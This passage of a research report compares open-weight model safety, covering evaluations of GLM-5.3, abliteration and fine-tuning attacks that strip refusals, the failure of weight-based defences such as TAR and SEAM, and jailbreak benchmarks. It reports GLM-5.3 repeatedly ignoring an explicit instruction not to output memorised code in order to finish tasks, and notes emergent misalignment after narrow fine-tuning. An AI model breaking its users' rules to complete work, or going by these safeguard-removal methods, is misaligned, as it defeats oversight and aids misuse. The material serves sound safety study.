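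CAISI's ExploitBench score of 61.1% is much higher than Anthropic's 50 out of 410, or about 12%, because CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored every attempt. Z.ai also combined the results of three runs for its own score, according to its model card, *glm 5.3* on Hugging Face. None of these figures is wrong, but they aren't comparable across evaluators.

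The two assessments broadly agree, given the dates. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report and roughly four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a model that trails the frontier by four months should perform about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's choice of comparison still makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the best closed models than it was, because stronger ones had appeared by September.

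Both evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and some of those models were available only to vetted users. So for ordinary customers of closed models, the gap in usable ability is smaller than four months, and the open model could even be ahead.

### Attack scenarios with the original weights

Irregular published its tests in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the firm ran the officially released weights through 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed.

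GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, but it was well short of the frontier. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. Counting every scenario that GLM-5.3 completed at least once is generous, because it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a single try.

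Irregular's finding of no refusals is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the same weights refused more than 90% of plainly harmful requests, because the tests differed. Irregular gave the model practical tasks to carry out as an agent, while Anthropic's refusal benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests. GLM-5.2 had shown the same difference between the two kinds of test.

It also means abliteration may add less to the risk than Anthropic's 100% figure suggests. Someone who presents an attack as a technical task can already get the original model to help. Abliteration matters more to people who state their purpose openly, or who want an agent to work unattended for hours without stopping to refuse.

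Irregular also found that the capability scores may partly reflect the model's memory of public code. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, so the model might do worse on private software that it had never seen in training.

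GLM-5.3 may also have relied on memory in ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in public code. This is less likely in Anthropic's browser session, because the model found flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so doing so doesn't necessarily exaggerate GLM-5.3's ability relative to theirs.

In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. This failure to follow instructions is unrelated to refusing harmful requests, but it matters to legitimate users. A company that downloads the model and relies on written rules to limit its agent may find that the agent breaks them when doing so helps it finish the task.

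### How far the other tests support Anthropic

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it keeps its weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing. The company had also released two new Claude models days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. The report ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors, and Vonk observes that this request could be sincere as well as convenient for Anthropic.

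The outside evidence supports some of Anthropic's claims better than others:

| Anthropic's claim | CAISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model | Agrees, and puts it about four months behind the frontier | Agrees, with three of 13 scenarios completed |
| The original model will help with attacks | Assessed ability rather than refusals | Agrees, with no refusals |
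| Abliteration removes most refusals at little cost in ability | Gives only a general warning about open weights | Tested only the original weights |

CAISI warned in its earlier assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust those are. This supports the principle behind Anthropic's third claim but not the specific refusal rates. The weights and the three benchmarks are public, so anyone with the hardware can check those rates, and Anthropic would run a considerable risk by exaggerating them.

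The paper's description of GLM-5.3 is easier to dispute than its numbers. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk notes that they don't mention the two-week delay. Yet the unmodified model refused plain requests about as often as Claude. "Without durable safeguards" would have been fairer, and it would apply to every open-weight model whose refusals people can edit out. The results are an argument against publishing the weights of very capable models, but they provide little evidence about whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than American developers do.

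Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, and it does not appear to have published a reply to Anthropic's report.

### What a delay can achieve

Two weeks of work on improving refusals can still protect people who use Z.ai's own service or run the original weights, and it may stop someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse. It does little against anyone willing to edit the weights or download an edited copy.

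The trusted access programme also stops working as a control once the weights are public. Even if Z.ai held back some sensitive functions, the released model was still the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model that either Irregular or CAISI had tested.

A delay is more useful if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Publishing weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to UK AISI (quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*), so the risk can only be prevented before publication. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before the tests had finished, which suggests that it saw them mainly as preparation for the release, although it could still have changed its mind.

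To inform that decision, the tests would have to include a version of the model with its refusals removed. Z.ai could easily have afforded the few thousand dollars that Anthropic's edit cost. It could then have judged the release by what the edited model could do, as FAR.AI's researchers recommend for any model that users can fine-tune. Z.ai would have learned very little about those capabilities from a high refusal rate in the original model.

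The delay could also have given defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model, but two weeks is short for this, since the maintainer has to write a patch for each flaw and every user has to install it. The delay probably made little difference to the defenders in Project Glasswing, who had already been using a model of similar ability for months. Defenders outside that programme had the most to gain, but only those Z.ai had selected as partners had access to GLM-5.3 during the delay.

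## Qwen, Llama and other families under identical weight changes

To learn whether one developer's models are easier to alter than another's, researchers have to attack the weights of both in the same way. An attack on a single developer's models, such as Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, doesn't allow that comparison. A few teams have made it, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which come in sizes small enough for a research group to retrain.

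Training settings that suit one model can ruin another, so when comparing model families, researchers usually keep the data and the kind of attack fixed but tune the remaining settings for each model. This is much closer to a fair comparison than FAR.AI's first test of DeepSeek and the closed models, where almost every detail differed.

### The gap between released and altered models

In July 2025 FAR.AI released software for testing an open-weight model before and after someone removes its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied it to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They wanted to know how much dangerous help a model could give as well as how often it agreed to help, so they measured the two separately and multiplied them:

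$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = a \times c$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Models rarely refuse these questions because most are harmless. The compliance rate $c$ is measured on 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which the researchers generated with DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. The safety gap is the altered model's effective dangerous capability minus the original model's.

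The researchers altered the models by abliteration, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with only safe answers. The table gives the compliance rate on the biological requests.

| Model | As released | Abliterated | 51 harmful examples | 1,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 67% | 58% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 92% | 79% | 78% |
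| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 73% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 99% | 78% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 98% | 92% | 94% |

The families differed most before any weight changes. Llama 3.1 8B answered almost none of the requests, while Qwen2.5 7B answered more than 40%. Abliteration removed that difference. Every model with at least 7 billion parameters on which it worked then answered at least 98% of requests.

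After harmful fine-tuning, the Llama models still refused more often than Qwen models of similar size, but the fine-tuning also did more damage to their ordinary answers. When another language model graded answers to harmless trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 93% to 70%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 93% to 88%. The Llama models may have refused more often because the training suited them less well, rather than because they were more resistant. Abliteration got past Llama's refusals almost completely and hardly affected its trivia score, so an attacker would have little reason to use fine-tuning instead.

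Harmless data weakened refusals here, as it had in the 2023 experiments on Llama-2. Many of the 1,000 safe examples were refusals of harmful requests, yet training on them raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate to 86%, higher than the 51 harmful examples did. Murphy and colleagues found only a limited effect from harmless data on the same model, so the effect probably depends heavily on the data and the length of training.

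None of the alterations changed the WMDP scores much in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The safety training had therefore taught these models to withhold their knowledge without removing it.

### What happens as models grow

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Multiplying their rounded figures for biology gives these values for abliteration:

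| Model | Capability as released | Capability after abliteration | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

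(Rounding explains small mismatches between the columns.)

The third column rises with size in both families because larger models have more knowledge. The gap changes less consistently with size. It shrinks between Llama's 8B and 70B models because the 70B model already answered 18% of the requests before the attack. In the Qwen family, it grows, partly because the larger original models refuse more requests.

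A small gap therefore doesn't mean that a model is safer. Qwen2.5 1.5B has the smallest gap in the table because its safety training was preventing so little. Harmful fine-tuning even lowered the compliance rate of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, from 74% to 51% and its WMDP biology score from 51% to 45%, which suggests that it damaged the model. The altered model's capability is a better guide to misuse than the gap, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were equal by that measure.

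The product is only an estimate. A model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question may be unable to guide someone through a laboratory procedure. The estimate also relies on the assumption that a model is as competent on harmful requests as on harmless ones. The researchers didn't publish a more direct test because a set of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous.

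Abliteration failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers failed to make a good abliterated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which they could run only in compressed form. These failures don't show that either model was resistant. Harmful fine-tuning raised the large Llama's compliance rate on the biological requests from 3% to 80%.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, testing nine attacks on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six of the attacks used harmful fine-tuning, including three kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, and one disturbed its internal activity while it answered. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, which also produced the Safety Gap Toolkit and developed jailbreak-tuning, so this is not a fully independent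 check of FAR.AI's earlier findings.

The study's main strength is that it accounts for lost capability. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They reported the highest StrongREJECT harmfulness score among the altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Without that limit, the full fine-tuning settings that produced the highest harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

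Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which sets a model's helpfulness against its safety training, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the choice of attack mattered less than it had for closed models, where vendors screen the fine-tuning data.

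The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters came from an American, a Chinese and a French family. Their average scores across the malicious attacks ranged only from 0.82 to 0.85, and their highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. These differences are about as small as such an experiment is likely to produce.

The starting score also matters. Mistral's safety-trained model scored 0.64 before any attack and 0.90 after the worst one. This was a smaller change than in most models, but only because the model already answered many harmful requests.

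### Small differences and the choice of judge

Hossain and colleagues found one difference between Qwen and Llama when they compared each family's base models with versions that had been trained further. After an attack, the further-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than their base versions. The further-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In Llama 3, the further-trained models usually became more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters.

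This doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba's safety training is more durable than Meta's, because a model can also get a lower StrongREJECT score by writing worse answers. The attacked Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions, but their harmful answers were also worse. The Llama models refused about as often as their base versions and wrote better answers. Meta's further training seems to have made its models more useful, including to attackers.

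The size of the difference also depends on the judge. The main scores come from a general-purpose language model following StrongREJECT's grading instructions, and the researchers repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained for the task. With the first judge, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B averaged 0.85 and Qwen3-8B at least 0.82, a gap of at most 0.03. With the second, they averaged 0.76 and 0.69, a gap of 0.07.

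A few runs on larger models suggest that they are no more resistant than smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8B version. Jailbreak-tuning gave almost the same result on the 32B and 8B Qwen models. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the two larger models differ too much in size for a comparison between families.

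### Defences built into the weights

Publishers of open weights can't control later fine-tuning, so most proposed defences are designed to preserve refusals after it. One of the best known, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that it still tends to refuse afterwards. SEAM instead links harmful and ordinary skills inside the model, so that training it to be more harmful should also make it less capable.

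Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences, including TAR, on Qwen3-8B and on the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Four of the defences changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Qwen and on the safety-trained Llama. TAR lowered the safety-trained Llama's average from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, but those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

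Most of these tests used the settings recommended by each defence's inventors, who had often designed it for a milder attack. The researchers therefore also tried a weaker attack, with little harmful data and few training steps, and tuned two of the defences against it. With the tuned settings, one of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced the base Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences left the score at 0.82 or higher.

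A defence like this could still help a user whose ordinary training data happens to contain a few harmful examples, though it won't stop a determined attacker. But the Booster result shows that a defence tested on only one model family may work much better or worse on another.

### Attacks the defences were not built for

Even a defence that withstood all fine-tuning would leave a model open to other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, by Kuo, Smith and Yadav, tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and against supplying the opening words of the model's answer. The tests used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families, including Google's Gemma. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

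| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence, no attack | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| No added defence, abliteration | 68 | 70 | 93 |
| SEAM, abliteration | 23 | 16 | 80 |
| SEAM, abliteration and supplied opening | 75 | 63 | 76 |
| TAR, abliteration | 16 | 26 | 76 |
| TAR, abliteration and supplied opening | 11 | 30 | 66 |

Gemma refused most reliably before abliteration and was the easiest to alter with it, so a model's original refusal rate was a poor predictor of how well its refusals would survive. Llama and Qwen had nearly equal results after abliteration, although Qwen had given twice as many harmful answers as Llama before it.

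SEAM seemed to protect the Llama and Qwen models against abliteration, but the protection largely disappeared when the researchers also supplied a short opening. On the Qwen model with SEAM, the opening alone raised the success rate from 1% to 34%. TAR protected Llama and Qwen much better than it protected Gemma.

These rates overstate what an attacker gets from one edited model, because the researchers made dozens of differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, 73% of requests were answered by at least one version, and 58% by a single version chosen in advance. With TAR, the figures were 26% and 6%. Someone with the weights can try many versions, and against TAR they would need to.

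The paper also contains inconsistent numbers. It gives abliteration's success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same test. It also gives two rates, 23% and 38%, for SEAM on the small Llama model. The general result, that both defences can be bypassed without fine-tuning, doesn't depend on these figures, but the inconsistencies make small differences between families hard to trust.

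TAR's better results came with a loss of general ability. On the 8B Llama model, it lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar loss in a version released by TAR's inventors, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore arise because the model became worse at answering any question. Kuo and colleagues measured general ability after abliteration only on the 8B Llama, so it is unclear how usable the altered Qwen and Gemma models were.

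They also propose a defence that simulates abliteration during training. Combined with TAR on the 8B Llama, it cut the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 77% to 43% and that of abliteration from 99% to 67%. Both attacks still often succeeded, but no other defence in the comparison did as well against both.

Kuo and colleagues argue that a lasting defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI partly tried this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount it used of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that reduction. Because the reduction was mild, the result is weak evidence of what more thorough filtering could achieve.

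### Narrow training and wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can damage behaviours other than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad advice about one subject begins to behave badly on others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports material. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside its training subject. The researchers classed 26.8% of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5% of the finance model's and 27.3% of the sports model's.

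The researchers also compared the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of misaligned answers before and after training. In a check on ten pairs of answers, each of the three models shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine. The medical model generated the answers, so the similar result for the other two suggests that different training data pushed the models in a similar direction.

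The three rates compare training on different subjects, so they can't be used to rank developers. They matter for open weights because a refusal test might miss this kind of damage. A fine-tuned copy could refuse an openly criminal request and still give dangerous advice in response to an innocent question.

### Chinese models as OpenAI's yardstick

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to the abilities a model already has. A well-funded attacker might also train the model to perform better on dangerous tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied both possibilities at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

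The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on tests of general ability. They then gave it a web browser and rewarded it for success on biology tasks, and separately trained it on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, far more than abliteration requires.

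OpenAI used the results to assess whether the worst version of gpt-oss would reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that it did not. OpenAI also used the results to assess whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. For this, the researchers compared it with three Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

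The comparison was unequal because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it but did not retrain any of the Chinese models. They used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past refusals on one biology test. They also tried a commercial research tool thought to be based on R1 as a substitute for a version of R1 that could browse the web. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst case for the Chinese models.

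Even with this advantage, the retrained gpt-oss was only slightly ahead in biology. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than R1 on finding errors in protocols. On free-response questions about biological threats, its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of all three Chinese models. It had a clear lead only on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. In external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than R1 with browsing.

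OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which strengthens its conclusion about that model in biology. Equivalent training would probably have improved the Chinese models too, making gpt-oss's lead even smaller. But without that training, the Chinese models' scores do not represent their worst case, and the study provides no evidence about whether gpt-oss was easier or harder to alter than DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen.

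Another problem with judging a release by what it adds to existing models is that each strong open-weight model makes the next one look less harmful, whichever country it comes from. Chinese releases helped OpenAI justify publishing gpt-oss, and a Chinese developer could now cite gpt-oss to justify its own release.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. One was to report refusals before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell whether a model refused a task or was incapable of it. METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with other models more easily than they can check OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss stayed below the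 threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### Altered copies in a terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorist activity. Each request was a single message without a jailbreak. The pilot included two altered models that anyone could download ready-made.

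The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned about the danger but gave the harmful content anyway. About a third of all responses gave practical help beyond what a web search would provide. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Those two figures show how little refusal remains in some of the circulating copies. They don't show which family is easier to alter, because outside developers had made the copies and nobody had applied the same method to several original models. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

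Among the models with their safeguards intact, the developer's nationality was a poor guide to safety. Anthropic's Claude and the Emirati model Falcon3 ranked safest, and the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind. Compliance rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar dependence on wording in cyber tests, and this result suggests that many developers' models share the weakness.

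### No consistently resistant family

No model family was the most resistant to alteration in every comparison. Llama kept more of its refusals than Qwen2.5 after a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, but Qwen3 ended up slightly less harmful than Llama 3 in TamperBench. Abliteration worked about equally well on Qwen and Llama. Gemma resisted abliteration least, but that result comes from one small model.

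Differences within a family can also be larger than those between families. As released, Llama 3.1 70B answered 39% of Dombrowski and colleagues' biological requests, Llama 3.3 70B answered 18%, and the 405B model answered 3%. A comparison with Qwen that included only one of these models could therefore depend heavily on which one was tested.

As in FAR.AI's first test of DeepSeek, models that score near the top of the scale could still differ in how well they resist attack. A more informative test would measure how much harmful data, computing time or trial and error it takes to bring each model to a given compliance rate. If one family needed a hundred times as much as another, that would matter to a casual attacker even though both eventually failed.

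The tested models are also a poor match for those that now cause the most concern. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones belonged to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations. None of these studies applied the same weight attack to a full-size DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi model and to an American model of similar size. The limited evidence on scale gives no reason to expect the full-size Chinese models to be more resistant, and abliteration removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals. But these studies did not test whether such models are easier to alter than American ones such as gpt-oss.

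## Safety tests by Chinese developers and research institutes

Z.ai seems to have published no results from its safety tests of GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The evaluation supports much of what outside testers had found. Chinese research institutes have also tested DeepSeek's models alongside models from American developers and other Chinese ones. None of these tests changed a model's weights, so they cover only plain requests and jailbreaks.

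### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's services add a filter that the company calls a risk control system. Software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and V3 judges whether the service should retract R1's answer. The standards cover crime, self-harm and privacy, require answers to comply with local policies, and forbid teaching people to bypass network restrictions. Anyone who runs R1 from the downloaded weights does so without this filter, so DeepSeek reported results with and without it.

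On six public benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 (higher is safer) with the filter and 85.9 without it. DeepSeek gave a separate unfiltered score only for HarmBench, where R1 fell from 89.3 to 35.0, so that benchmark accounts for the whole drop in the average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6, OpenAI's o1 93.6 and GPT-4o 92.2.

DeepSeek attributes the HarmBench result to copyright questions, since R1 writes out song lyrics when asked. But these questions make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so they are unlikely to explain all of the 65% failure rate. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0, so some of the harmful content was only in the reasoning.

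DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It divided harm into 28 kinds under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and ethical problems in settings such as families and schools. None of the headings is political. For each kind, it wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each answer as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer that warns of the risk) or a rejection. DeepSeek then repeated the test after randomly combining the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

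| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
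| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the plain questions, slightly more than GPT-4o and well over twice as many as Claude. For questions about illegal behaviour, its rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%, and DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only of the filtered service.

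R1 did much worse under jailbreaks, giving unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. That is not far below the 94% that CAISI later measured for R1-0528, and because DeepSeek reported the figure itself, it is hard to blame on a hostile evaluator. The American models' scores include the effects of any filters their vendors use, so the fairest comparison for the unfiltered R1 is the unfiltered V3. Both come from the same base model, yet jailbreaks got unsafe answers from V3 only 36.4% of the time. The difference must therefore come from DeepSeek's later training or, if the judge counted harmful content in R1's reasoning, from that reasoning.

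For the safety part of that later training, DeepSeek labelled the answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a separate model on them to score R1's responses. But it used general data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It says longer training with such rewards risked teaching the model to exploit the scoring. The short use of these rewards could help explain the weak result, though DeepSeek did not test whether more safety training would have made R1 more resistant.

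With the filter, jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain questions, probably because the templates contained text that made the filter more likely to block them. DeepSeek built both the filter and the set of jailbreaks, so the 4.3% may not hold for attacks it hadn't anticipated. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article from the China Media Project, disputes that the filter solves the problem. Its researchers used a simple, years-old type of jailbreak on DeepSeek's website and easily obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs. They give no success rate, so their result shows that the filter can fail but not how often.

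DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. The unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% overall, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and the filter raised its score to 85.9%. DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar filter, and published its review prompt for them to adapt.

### Safety by a Chinese government standard

Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3 within weeks of R1's release. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark that follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. The benchmark covers discrimination, violations of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and requirements for specific services.

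The benchmark's multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises risky content. R1 answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 84.2% for V3 and 91.1% for the best model, Alibaba's older Qwen1.5-72B. R1 did particularly badly on questions about values, scoring 64.9% compared with V3's 92.0%.

These scores partly measure political conformity. One published example concerns sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which China and the Philippines both claim. The researchers count V3's choice as a misjudgement. R1 chose none of the options and gave what they call a safe response. If the automatic scoring marked such responses as wrong, R1's low score may partly reflect caution. A model could also lose marks for an answer that evaluators elsewhere would consider balanced.

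The other part of the benchmark consists of risky questions that a model should refuse. R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%, compared with 77.7% for the best Qwen model. Yet the researchers judged none of R1's answers harmful, and only 0.43% of V3's. A model can respond to a risky question without saying anything dangerous, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harm. This also makes the results hard to compare with Cisco's 100% for R1. Zhang and colleagues used no jailbreaks and compared DeepSeek only with other Chinese models, most of them much smaller.

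### Jailbreak results from two Beijing institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence defined harm in a way closer to American tests. Its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), written with researchers at Peking University, is mainly about the abilities of reasoning models but includes a small safety test. Language models generated new requests from HarmBench examples, and people checked and edited them. This produced 20 requests in each of six categories, none of them political: chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity, misinformation, and general harm. The researchers also wrote 96 jailbreak prompts and scored all the answers with StrongREJECT's method.

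| Model | Harmful answers, 120 plain requests | Harmful answers, 96 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first version, reasoning on | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version, reasoning on | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 1.7% | 0.0% |
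| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Grok 3 mini | 50.0% | 76.0% |

The newer DeepSeek models resisted jailbreaks better than V3-0324, although they answered plain harmful requests almost as often. This is more encouraging than CAISI's finding that V3.1 was no more secure than R1-0528. But differences in hosting may explain some of the improvement. The researchers tested most models through their developers' APIs, but DeepSeek had withdrawn its older models from its API, so they used a mixture of DeepSeek's service and other hosts for the DeepSeek models. If they ran the older models without DeepSeek's filter and V3.1 with it, the results would overstate how much the models themselves improved. After Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B, successful jailbreaks fell by a similar amount, and the model also answered far fewer plain harmful requests.

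CAISI's 2025 comparison published no separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In this study, gpt-oss gave no harmful answers to the jailbreaks, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model this easy to jailbreak. The researchers say that open-weight reasoning models "may tend to" be more vulnerable. The table gives limited support for this, because Grok 3 mini, a closed model, did worse than any DeepSeek or Qwen model.

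According to an automated reading of its reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 identified possible controversy in every harmful request, but 31.9% of its answers still contained enough detail to be potentially harmful. Xu and colleagues had observed similar behaviour in a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, whereas the R1 tested here was unaltered.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners ran a much larger test in early 2026. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, divide AI risk into 94 kinds, from privacy to the loss of human control. The part closest to the other tests covers privacy, illegal use, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content. Politics enters through misinformation, which includes "historical or political distortion", and through help with threats to national security. The researchers asked the questions plainly and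 then applied five kinds of jailbreak:

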